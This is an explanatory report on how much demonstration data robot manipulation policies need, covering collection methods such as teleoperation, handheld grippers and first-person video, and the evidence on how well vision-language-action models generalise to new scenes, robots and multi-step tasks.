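Differences in speed are a problem even among good operators. Two people may move a slice of bread along exactly the same path, one twice as fast as the other. If a policy predicts action chunks of fixed length, its training data then pairs the same starting image with two different correct answers, a short movement and a long one. A different path around an obstacle, by contrast, is a real alternative that the policy should learn.

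Shi and colleagues trained a small network to predict the typical speed for a given image, then used it to recut each recorded chunk to cover the usual distance along the same path. With the same 10% sample of AgiBot World, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, the same score the uncorrected model reached with 2.5 times as much pre-training data. Correcting only the fine-tuning data also helped. On two tasks, the corrected model did better with 60 demonstrations than the uncorrected one did with 120. The method doesn't suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

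### Tasks that need exactness

The rule of 50 demonstrations per environment comes from tasks that forgive small errors. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured what happens as the tolerance shrinks. They worked entirely in simulation, with a standard Diffusion Policy. In the main task, a robot arm inserts a square peg into a square hole, and the clearance between them ranges from 10 millimetres down to 4. They found that the number of demonstrations $N$ needed for a fixed success rate follows

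$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n ,$$

where $P$ is the clearance, $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants, and $c$ is the finest precision that the system can reach with any amount of data. For peg insertion, $c$ was 2.35 millimetres. As $P$ approaches $c$, the fraction grows without limit, and $N$ grows much faster still.

The table works out the formula for two success rates. It assumes base-2 logarithms, because 2 is the only commonly used base for which the paper's two sets of constants agree.

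| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28 million |

Xu and colleagues trained on sets of roughly 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so the larger numbers are extrapolations, and each point comes from a single training run. Still, the amount of data needed rises so steeply that a laboratory could spend years collecting it. Going from 50% to 90% success takes about five times as much data at 10 millimetres and more than 150 times as much at 5 millimetres.

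The limit $c$ depends on the whole set-up, so engineers have other ways to lower it. Removing the wrist camera raised $c$ from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres. Cleaner demonstrations lowered it to 1.27. The original demonstrations came from a program that made two extra alignment movements at the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres. Those movements were hard to learn because similar images were paired with different actions. A program that pushed the peg straight in succeeded only about half the time, but its successful attempts made better training data.

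Variety reduced precision in this task. When Xu and colleagues varied only the positions of the objects, and kept their angles and sizes and the hole fixed, $c$ fell to 1.00 millimetre. A factory that always inserts the same peg therefore has good reason to keep its data narrow. A household robot would need both variety and precision.

### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

If some demonstrations are useless or harmful, a laboratory can try to find them and leave them out. Data selection methods estimate how much each demonstration helps the policy. Retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn would measure this directly, but it is far too slow. Recent methods instead use influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining.

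In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) train a policy on all the data and run it repeatedly, counting each run as +1 if the robot succeeds and −1 if it fails. They then estimate how much each demonstration pushed the policy towards the actions the policy took in each run. Demonstrations that encouraged the actions in successful runs score high, and those that encouraged the actions in failed runs score low. On RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks, policies trained on less than a third of the data matched the best available ones. Agia and colleagues report similar gains on real robots.

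Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, avoid the test runs. They start from a few trusted demonstrations of the desired behaviour and look for training examples that would teach the network the same thing. Each example, an observation $s$ with its action $a$, would shift the network's weights in some direction $g(s,a)$, scaled to length 1. The score of a training example is its closest match among the trusted examples $\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}$:

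$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}} g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a).$$

A score near 1 means that training on either example would change the network in much the same way. Taking the highest score among the trusted examples works better than averaging their scores, since a trusted example of screwing in a bolt is of little use for judging an example of reaching for one. Lee and colleagues then average the scores over each demonstration and keep the best demonstrations whole. When they picked single timesteps instead, they got too many grasps and too few approaches. In one simulated test, they used 10 trusted demonstrations to sort 100 successful attempts from 100 failures. Across their tests, the method beat earlier selection methods by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on real robots.

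Sorting successes from failures is easier than ranking a set of good demonstrations, so the gains from selection may be smaller for datasets like RT-1's, which contained only successes. Lee and colleagues also score examples by prediction error, which is an imperfect guide to success. CUPID measures success directly, but this requires running the robot first. In both methods, the ranking depends on the behaviour the laboratory wants, so a demonstration that is useless for opening a cabinet may be valuable for folding a shirt. Selection is therefore easier to apply when fine-tuning for a known task than when pre-training a general model.

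Agia and colleagues also use their scores to choose which new recordings to add to an existing dataset. With this method, a laboratory could record briefly in many environments, train a first policy, and keep only the demonstrations that improve it.

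## Can collection keep pace with the data these models need?

Teleoperation can't keep pace if robots need nearly as much data as language models, because an hour of work yields at most an hour of recording. Developers have avoided this limit by recording people instead of robots, and the largest datasets have grown a hundredfold in under two years. These recordings are cheaper, but they lack some of the information a robot needs, including the forces at its fingertips. No one yet knows how much data would be enough.

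### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of the shortfall comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he cited a calculation by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings held about one year of data, consistent with the 10,000 hours used to train π0. Many people and robots working in parallel had collected it in less than a year. Goldberg concluded that, at that rate, a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset was 100,000 years away.

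Goldberg accepts that large datasets will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he questions how soon. He considered two faster sources of data and found both unreliable for handling objects. Simulators work well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but they get the friction and small deformations of contact slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover precise three-dimensional finger motions from it.

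Goldberg proposes building robots that do commercially useful work and record data as they do it. Engineers would combine established methods such as motion planning with machine learning to make a robot reliable enough for customers to buy. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, sells package-sorting machines built this way. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a human operator then helps. Over four years the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data. Goldberg also gives Waymo's robot taxis as an example.

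Ambi's 22 years of data are about 20 times the largest teleoperated dataset of the time, but they cover a narrow job in similar surroundings. At 5.5 years of data per year, Ambi would need 18,000 years to close the 100,000-year gap. A fleet of 10,000 robots working around the clock would need ten years. Closing the gap this way therefore depends on selling many robots for many different jobs.

### What an hour of teleoperation takes

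Goldberg told The Robot Report (*Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, 2025) that eight hours of teleoperation give eight hours of data. Real projects collect data more slowly. Amirian and colleagues note that DROID's 350 hours took 50 people 12 months, or seven hours of data per person. DROID's collectors worked in hundreds of places, which explains some of the slowness. But *HiFi-UMI* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern at a single site, where 100 two-armed robots in a purpose-built hall of 4,000 square metres produced AgiBot World's 2,976 hours, about 30 hours per robot.

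Wei and colleagues' teleoperation sessions needed two people, one to steer the robot and one to reset the scene, watch for accidents and help the robot recover. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

Hardware has become cheaper. The blog essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* puts a single Franka research arm at about 30,000 dollars and a complete four-arm Mobile ALOHA kit at slightly more. Cheaper arms let a laboratory run more stations, but each station still needs an operator for every hour of data.

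### The debate in *Science Robotics*

The same issue of the journal included *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), the written version of a debate that Goldberg moderated in May at a robotics conference in Atlanta. Three researchers argued for data and three for models, meaning explicit mathematical descriptions of how robots and objects behave.

Daniela Rus of MIT, arguing for the data side, said that physics gives clean models only for controlled settings and that first-principles models can't capture tasks such as folding laundry at all (MIT CSAIL, *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*). Her colleague Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As its demonstrations grew to cover more tasks, it began to recover from mistakes in ways engineers had once programmed by hand.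 Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued that data had given a fragmented field a common foundation, and that researchers would need to do a lot of empirical work before they could explain the results.

By contrast, Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland said that scaling up is wasteful because only new kinds of data add information. Frank Park of Seoul National University called human data collection tedious and expensive, and warned that a robot that handles slightly more than 99% of situations can still fail catastrophically in the rest. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT saw the question as how to trade data off against prior knowledge.

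According to Grassmann (2025), in *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, the speakers each argued an assigned side for three minutes and then moved towards their own views, which all favoured some mixture. MIT CSAIL accordingly describes Garg as an advocate of a hybrid approach.

Goldberg's estimate depends mainly on how much a robot has to learn from recordings. A method with strong inductive biases, meaning structure that its designers build in, might need far less than 100,000 years of data. Rus similarly suggested that networks other than transformers would need less data. Billard's complaint about repetition fits the evidence that 50 demonstrations per environment are enough for simple tasks. Her view does not explain Tedrake's apple slicer as easily, since nobody had written a model of recovery for it to follow.

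### The arithmetic two years on

The table converts the largest datasets since π0 into years of continuous recording.

| Dataset | Date | Hours | Years | How people recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Oct 2024 | 10,000 | 1.1 | teleoperated robots |
| GEN-0 | Nov 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | wearable devices |
| GEN-1 | Apr 2026 | 500,000 | 57 | wearable devices |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | July 2026 | 100,000 | 11 | handheld grippers |
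| Dyna-2 | Aug 2026 | 1 million | 114 | first-person video |

The largest set grew a hundredfold in 22 months but is still only about a thousandth of the 100,000-year target. At that pace, it would reach the target around 2029, but much of the growth came from switching to a cheaper source, which developers can do only once. Collections of robot recordings have grown much more slowly, from π0's 10,000 hours to about 20,000, so Goldberg's pessimism about teleoperation has held up well.

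Collection rates have risen too. At the 10,000 new hours a week that Generalist reported for GEN-0, reaching 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. The humanoid-robot company Figure has since claimed, in *Introducing Index*, that people using its app upload 4.9 years of video a day, enough to reach that total in 56 years. Figure is aiming for a hundred times that rate, which would cut the time to seven months. The current rate may be a recent peak, since it equals almost an hour a day from each of the app's 44,000 weekly users. Figure has paid its contributors 15 million dollars, a little under a dollar for each of the 16 million videos uploaded, and has committed more than a billion dollars to data and computation over the next 12 months.

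The 100,000-year target is very rough. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break takes in about 20,000 tokens an hour, or about 17.5 trillion tokens in 100,000 years. That fits Potter's figure of tens of trillions for the biggest models. GPT-3 was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, which a person could read in 1,700 years. If GPT-3 were the standard, the gap would be about 60 times smaller.

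Reading time is also an odd way to measure robot data. An ALOHA robot records 14 joint positions 50 times a second, or 2.5 million numbers an hour. If each number counted as a token, recording 17.5 trillion tokens would take about 800 years instead of 100,000. But neighbouring timesteps are nearly identical, so there is no good reason to prefer either estimate.

Robots may not need as much data as chatbots, because web data supplies much of what a VLA has to learn and demonstrations mainly have to teach movement. Goldberg suspects robots will need more, because physical skills are more complex than language.

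Tests on robots give a more direct but very uncertain estimate of the data needed. The rough fit to Xiaomi's results suggests that 95% success on its four tasks would take about 4 million hours of data, or 460 years. Estimates from the *Open-HumanWAM* results range from 1,600 years to many times Goldberg's figure, depending on the formula. If 4 million hours of video were enough, Figure's app could collect them in about three months, but the estimate from Xiaomi's results is for recordings from handheld grippers, which contain more information about movement than plain video.

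### Handheld grippers

UMI, the first widely used handheld gripper, had one wide-angle camera and estimated its position from that camera's images. This method fails when the picture blurs or the wall behind is blank. Wei and colleagues at the company Simple AI also put cameras on the operator's head and use them to track both hands. Their device locates each gripper to within about 3 millimetres. They have collected more than 20,000 hours of data with it, about twice π0's total.

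Most developers pre-train on handheld recordings and then fine-tune on the robot. Wei and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning needs data collected on a robot. They fine-tuned three models on four tasks: wiping a stain, folding a shirt, inserting a remote control into a box, and sorting fruit and vegetables. One copy of each model learned from handheld demonstrations and the other from teleoperation. Each copy then made 160 attempts on a real two-armed robot.

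| Model | Handheld demonstrations | Teleoperated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| StarVLA-QwenPI | 51.3% | 53.8% |
| π0.5 | 77.5% | 74.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 56.9% | 57.5% |

The results are close, but with 160 attempts per copy, chance could hide a gap of about ten points. The team recorded the teleoperated data in the test room and the handheld data elsewhere, which gave the teleoperated copies an advantage. However, the handheld copies learned from 3,200 demonstrations per task, while the teleoperated copies learned from about 300.

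Another of their experiments shows how much that tenfold difference mattered. On the remote-control task, π0.5 succeeded in 37.5% of 40 attempts after 400 handheld demonstrations, 65% after 800, 70% after 1,600 and 85% after 3,200. It reached 77.5% with about 300 teleoperated demonstrations. For this task, one teleoperated demonstration was worth at least five handheld ones, partly because the room was familiar.

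Handheld demonstrations are much quicker to make. The 3,200 for each task lasted 10 to 20 hours in total, or 11 to 23 seconds each, while the teleoperated ones lasted 36 to 84 seconds. Wei and colleagues say that a usable teleoperated demonstration takes several times as much working time and occupies two people. Labour costs for fine-tuning may therefore be roughly equal. Handheld collection saves on robots and allows recording in many places at once.

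The method also worked without any robot demonstrations. When Wei and colleagues first pre-trained StarVLA-QwenPI on 4,000 hours of handheld data, its success rate rose by 18.1 points, to about 69%. The test favoured the handheld device, because the robot carried the same gripper and wrist cameras. A robot with a different hand would have more to adapt to. The recordings also showed too few corrections after a bad grasp. Trained on them, LingBot-VA often grasped the remote control decisively but needed several tries when the grip was imperfect. It scored 42.5% on that task, against 50% for the copy trained on teleoperated data.

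### Video of people at work

First-person video is cheaper still because it needs only a person with a camera. For HubEgo-100K, 12,227 people strapped phones to their heads and recorded their own jobs, including bricklaying, sewing and watch repair. The first release has 10,124 hours from 15,548 environments, compared with DROID's 564 scenes. The median contributor recorded only 21 minutes, so no single workplace dominates. Figure began collecting similar video in 2025, when its *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes.

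Raw video hours overstate the supply of usable data. *Open-HumanWAM* started with about 104,000 hours and kept 50,000 after filtering for visible hands, steady motion and activity. If Figure had to discard a similar share of its videos, it would collect usable data at about half the rate of raw video.

Software still can't recover precise motion from video, as Goldberg objected, but approximate motion has turned out to be useful. More than 40,000 of *Open-HumanWAM*'s 50,000 hours are internet videos in which software estimated wrist positions. A model pre-trained on the whole set and fine-tuned on 50 robot demonstrations per task controlled a real robot as it stacked cups, folded towels, put things away in a drawer and tidied a desk. With a new tablecloth or different lighting, it succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, while a copy trained without the human video succeeded in one.

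*Open-HumanWAM* also compared equal amounts of human video and teleoperated robot recordings as pre-training data, using tests in simulation. At 100 hours, the robot recordings were slightly better in unfamiliar scenes. At 5,000 hours, human video led by 52% to 46% with new backgrounds, and by 28% to 22% when lighting, clutter and table height changed too. A thousand hours of video also beat 5,000 hours of robot data. This is the best evidence that the hours in Goldberg's comparison aren't interchangeable, and that the switch to video did more than add hours.

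Estimated hand motions made a large difference in a smaller experiment with 1,000 hours of video. A model that learned only to predict the next images succeeded in 13% of attempts with new backgrounds, while another trained on the same video, with hand motions for half of it, reached 35%. *Ego4WAM* (2026) reports that these motion labels become costly at scale, but that unlabelled video still helps, raising success on a hard set of simulated tasks from 3% to 9%.

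Video of people also has to resemble what the robot sees and does. *EgoWAM* (2026) notes that training one policy on both human and robot data depends on matching viewpoint, speed and body movement closely. Most first-person video comes from a single camera on the head, while many robots also have cameras on their wrists. In one version of the *Open-HumanWAM* model, adding wrist cameras during fine-tuning cut the success rate with new backgrounds from 46% to about 34%, but another version lost much less.

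Robots still need some data of their own. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot recordings raised success without fine-tuning from 20% to 30.5% across 20 real tasks, but the robot still failed at more than two thirds of its attempts. Human video does reduce the fine-tuning data required. In simulated scenes with new backgrounds, a model pre-trained on 5,000 hours of human video did better with five robot demonstrations per task than a model without that pre-training did with 50.

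### Contact and touch

Simulation, which Goldberg distrusted for manipulation, can produce recordings without any human time per hour of data. RT-1's half a million simulated pick-ups transferred well to real objects, so his objection doesn't cover simple grasping. It applies more strongly to jobs such as insertion or wiping, where the robot has to control force and a small error in friction changes the outcome. (Software can also multiply a few human demonstrations into many simulated ones.)

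Video has a different problem with contact, since it doesn't record force. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that this would defeat attempts by companies such as Figure and Tesla to train humanoid robots on videos of people's hands. Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for some of the same work.

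Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded in speech, images and language after engineers had converted the raw signal into a form that kept what mattered. Speech recognisers, for example, split sound into short frames and frequency bands, using techniques that grew out of telephone engineering. Touch has no equivalent, because nobody has developed a technology to capture, store and replay it. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, some 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks concludes that a network trained on video alone lacks the information that dexterity depends on, and he expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

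To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles and drops matches, and the task takes four times as long. The example only partly supports his point, because she still lit the match using vision and the remaining sensation in her hand.

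Results on robots are similarly mixed. Dyna-2 learned to turn a key in a lockbox mostly from video, and π0.5 learned to insert a remote control from handheld recordings without touch data. Both tasks are narrow, though, and a robot can do them partly by sight. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, says that tasks with several force-dependent steps remain well beyond what today's VLAs can do reliably.

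Brooks's objection also applies to much of the data that video is replacing. Teleoperators usually feel little of what the robot touches. The glove on Wei and colleagues' gripper lets the operator feel the object, but the device records only images, motion and how far the gripper is open. ALOHA captures some force indirectly, through the difference between the leader and follower arms' joint positions.

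Some laboratories do record touch. Rus's group at MIT fits volunteers with sensors that measure fingertip pressure, muscle movement and gaze while they chop vegetables and pour liquids. Another MIT group mounts a robot hand with touch sensors next to the operator's own hand. The operator's fingers steer the robot hand, which handles the object. Both methods need special equipment for each person recording, whereas HubEgo-100K reached thousands of workplaces because its contributors needed only a phone.

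## Do models trained on large demonstration sets generalise to new situations?

Cheaper recordings help only if robots trained on them can cope with situations that nobody recorded. The models of 2022 to 2024 usually couldn't, and a small shift of the camera or an object could cut a model's success rate from over 90% to almost zero. Models trained on more varied data do much better in new rooms and with new objects. But on the hardest current tests, even the best of these models, working alone, fail at most tasks that combine familiar skills in a new way.

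### The argument that coverage can't work

In *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Li and Brock (2026) doubt that collecting more demonstrations will produce general robots. People who record demonstrations are good at the tasks, so their recordings cover only a small part of the situations a robot will meet. Someone who opens a door with a key hardly ever jams it, so a jammed key is missing from the data however often they repeat the task. A network trained on such recordings can interpolate between the movements it has seen, but it has little to guide it outside that range.

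Li and Brock think contact makes this worse. When a robot pushes a key against a lock, a tiny difference in angle decides whether the key slides in or wedges, and the forces and images differ greatly between the two outcomes. They call the function a network would have to learn "basically chaotic" and see little hope of learning it from any number of examples. They conclude that robots need inductive biases designed for the task. Their own robots, which feel their way along surfaces and joints, start from a single demonstration. If they are right, data collection will be the bottleneck for a company that relies on recordings, because it will need more of them for every new site and every new robot.

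### Robots that replay their training

Tests of the early models strongly support the interpolation claim. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of RT-1, the retrained RT-1-X, both sizes of Octo, and OpenVLA on 18,604 scenes generated in a simulator. Across 1,000 random scenes per task, the best model picked up the named object in 34.4% of scenes. No model succeeded in more than 13% of scenes at moving one object next to another, or in more than 3% at putting one on top of or inside another. Putting four distracting objects on the table cut the average pick-up rate from 17.3% to 8.3%.

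The team then took the 1,434 runs that had succeeded and repeated each three times under altered conditions. With the light up to 20 times brighter or dimmer, 61% still succeeded. When the team moved and turned the camera slightly, only 34% did. OpenVLA, whose image networks had learned from a wide range of pictures, repeated about 80% of its successes under new lighting, while Octo repeated fewer than 20%.

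The problem is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. The models were trained on real camera images, so the simulator was already unfamiliar to them before the lighting changed. Octo also starts each movement from random numbers, so some of its 82 successes might not have recurred even in an identical scene.

Tests on LIBERO avoid the first difficulty, because the models train in the same simulator. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which most VLA developers report results, often above 90%. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with the objects moved very slightly. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one of the two works that Li and Brock cite for their interpolation claim, changed one thing at a time in these tasks. The table shows success rates for OpenVLA, its 2025 revision OpenVLA-OFT (which also has a wrist camera) and π0.

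| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |

The amount of demonstration data explains little of how well these models generalise. When the main camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with its wrist camera and 16.8% without it. A version of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens scored 66.4%, four times the standard version's score. Two changes at once hurt OpenVLA-OFT more than their separate effects would predict, so demonstrations that cover each kind of variation separately may not be enough.

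Some models barely used the instruction. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well when Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the soup, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to keep fetching the original object. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-PRO* that the robot still closed its gripper on the spot where a bottle of salad dressing usually stood after the bottle had been removed. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". Models that could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on failed when given a single instruction to do both.

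OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all scored near zero on most tests in which Zhou and colleagues moved the objects or changed the task. π0.5 did a little better than the others. It scored 38% on one group of tasks, and objects could be moved about twice as far before it failed every time.

LIBERO's design encourages this kind of memorisation. Its training data has a fixed camera, and objects hardly move, so a network can reach a near-perfect score by replaying a movement. The results show that broad pre-training did not prevent π0 from memorising when the final stage of training was narrow. They are weaker evidence of how a model would behave after fine-tuning on varied data. Fei and colleagues tested that separately by generating more than 20,000 varied demonstrations in the simulator and continuing to train a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them.

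| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| All seven kinds of change | 67.9% | 79.5% |

The new demonstrations contained the same kinds of change as the test, so the model was still interpolating, but over a much wider range. This nearly solved the problem of changed camera angles. It helped little with unfamiliar starting poses, where the robot has to work out a different motion instead of recognising the same scene from another angle.

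The best systems now score much higher on both benchmarks. *ΔWAM* (2026), a world-action model, succeeds in 87.8% of the LIBERO-Plus tests and π0.5 in 85.7%, compared with 53.6% for π0 in 2025. ΔWAM reached this without large-scale robot pre-training, although it still has trouble with changed viewpoints and large rearrangements. On LIBERO-PRO's tests with swapped positions and redirected instructions, where the 2025 models nearly all failed, *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) reports 86.8% success.

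### How pooled data teaches the wrong cue

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, looked for a cause of poor generalisation in the training data. They asked three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the pool's Bridge recordings. All three instead reached for a Coke can, as in a task that appears only in the RT-1 recordings. The researchers call this shortcut learning, meaning that the network relies on an irrelevant feature, such as the background or camera angle, that happened to accompany a particular action in training.

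A pool like Open X-Embodiment makes such shortcuts easy to learn. Each laboratory recorded a few tasks in one or two places with its own cameras, so the look of the scene gives away which laboratory it is, and the laboratory gives away the likely task. Xing and colleagues work this out for a pool of two equally large datasets that have no tasks and no viewpoints in common:

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

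Here $u$ is what the robot should do and $v$ is an irrelevant feature such as the viewpoint. $\bar I$ measures how well one predicts the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). $C$ is the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each dataset, summed over the datasets and measured in bits. If each laboratory records one task from one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1, so a network can infer the task from the viewpoint and ignore the instruction. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each dataset, $C$ is 8 and $\bar I$ falls to one third. Doubling the number of demonstrations of the same tasks from the same viewpoints changes neither $C$ nor $\bar I$.

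The team tested the idea on a real arm by fine-tuning π0 on two sets of demonstrations, one showing one object from camera A and the other showing a second object from camera B. When asked for the second object from camera A, π0 succeeded 20% of the time and often fetched the first object. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised success to 75% and eliminated the mix-ups. Using software to generate each image from the other camera's viewpoint instead raised success to 55%. In both cases the new data helped because it broke the link between viewpoint and task.

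Variety can also make things worse. In simulation, the team increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. One model's success in unfamiliar conditions then dropped to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the task exactly. The finding that more environments improve robots' performance therefore holds only if the environments vary independently of the tasks, as they did when the Tsinghua-led team recorded the same task in 32 places.

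Xing and colleagues did not identify which shortcuts the large models use, and their controlled experiments involved only two small datasets at a time. Their explanation fits the failures of RT-1-X, Octo and OpenVLA well, because all three were trained on the pool. It should apply less to the newest collections. Xiaomi, for example, recorded with one type of device in a very large number of places, so the look of a scene should reveal less about the task.

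### Does contact set a limit?

The evidence that contact limits learning from demonstrations is mixed. Xu and colleagues' peg-insertion tests found a level of precision that no amount of data could reach, but a wrist camera and cleaner demonstrations moved that limit. Large-scale pre-training has also helped most on some contact-dependent tasks, such as putting away shoes in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*. Dyna-2's lockbox task resembles those Li and Brock use to make their case.

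Li and Brock's own experiments don't settle whether models trained on large demonstration sets generalise to new situations, because the neural networks they compared with their method learned from only 30 demonstrations and had no robot pre-training.

They also move too quickly from the physics to the policy. The path of a wedged key may be impossible to predict, but a robot that takes new images or force readings many times a second only has to notice that the key has stopped moving, back off and try again. That response can be much the same for many kinds of jam, and a network could learn it from recordings that contain jams and recoveries. Skilled people rarely produce such recordings, and most datasets leave out the force readings that would reveal a jam early. The missing failures are therefore the more serious part of the objection, but developers can do something about them, for example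 by keeping clumsy demonstrations in the pre-training data, as π0's developers did.

### New places and new robots

Robots do not always need new data for each new site if they have already learned the task. Xiaomi's model and π0.5 both worked in unfamiliar rooms without extra recordings.

VLABench, another simulated benchmark, measures how much performance a model loses when conditions change. Models learn ten tasks from 500 demonstrations each, then attempt the same tasks with unfamiliar object categories or new surface textures.

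| Test | π0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| New categories of object | 38.2% | 53.0% |
| New textures | 44.9% | 62.6% |

Xiaomi's model kept 70% of its success rate with new categories of object, while π0.5 kept 58%. With new textures, the figures were 83% and 69%. Xiaomi's model also performed better in familiar conditions.

Generalising to a new robot body is harder than generalising to a new room. Xiaomi used thousands of hours of recordings from its own robots to transfer skills from handheld grippers, though a developer needs to collect such recordings only once per type of robot, not once per customer.

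### New combinations of familiar skills

The hardest test of generalisation is a task that no demonstration showed, and RoboCasa365 includes such tasks in simulated kitchens. Models train on 100 demonstrations of each training task and then attempt 50 test tasks. The training data covers 18 single skills and 16 multi-step tasks from this set, but not the other 16 multi-step tasks. The figures for the first four models in the table come from Xiaomi's paper of July 2026, and those for Paimon-0 come from a leaderboard snapshot of 3 October in *Axiom-0* (2026), which also reports its own model's results.

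| Model | Single skills | Familiar multi-step jobs | New multi-step jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 15.7% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| π0.5 | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| ABot-M0.6 | 79.4% | 48.3% | 7.9% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 80.2% | 57.1% | 32.1% |
| Paimon-0 | 79.3% | 55.8% | 36.7% |
| Axiom-0 | 86.2% | 60.1% | 37.6% |

π0.5's large pre-training set more than doubled its success at single skills compared with Diffusion Policy, which had no pre-training, but made no difference to new multi-step jobs. Part of the reason is that errors multiply. A robot that completes each step 40% of the time finishes a three-step job only about 6% of the time, close to π0.5's score on the familiar ones. At 80% per step, the figure for three steps is about 51%, and Xiaomi's model beats that on familiar jobs but falls well short of it on new ones. Something beyond the reliability of each step is missing.

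*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a tougher benchmark, with 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, grouped by ability. The generalisation tasks have unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and target objects, with up to 25 distracting objects on the table. In one of the memory tasks, the robot watches another arm drop objects into a basket and has to repeat the order.

| Ability tested | π0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
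|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Precision | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Long tasks | 14.7% | 23.7% |
| Memory | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| Open-ended instructions | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| Average | 6.9% | 13.9% |

Xiaomi had the best average success rate in July, at 13.9%. By 4 August the model G0.5 had reached 14.9%, according to the leaderboard in *XPolicyLab* (2026).

Xiaomi's model, pre-trained on 100,000 hours of recordings, fails at more than two thirds of new multi-step jobs and about six out of seven RoboDojo attempts. Critics can say this looks nothing like the general competence that supporters promised. Supporters can answer that, of the two models in this table, it had by far the more recorded hours and failed less often on every ability. Its lead over ABot-M0.6 in RoboCasa365 was also largest on new tasks. The two were less than a point apart on single skills, but Xiaomi's model was four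 times as successful on new multi-step jobs.

The supporter's answer depends on comparing models that differ in more than their data. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is larger than π0.5, starts from a newer vision-language model and uses a different training procedure. The obvious cause of its low memory score is that it receives only the current images, not earlier ones. Xiaomi's own sweep is better evidence that data helped, because it used one network throughout.

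Training recipes can also matter more than the choice of model. *Riemann-1.0* (2026) trains models on 300 RoboCasa365 tasks, then fine-tunes them on the 50 test tasks. Under that recipe, Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 scores 33.3% on the "new" multi-step jobs, whereas its successor, GR00T-N1.6, scores 1.7% in Xiaomi's comparison. The two sets of scores can't be compared, because jobs included in a model's training are hardly new to it.

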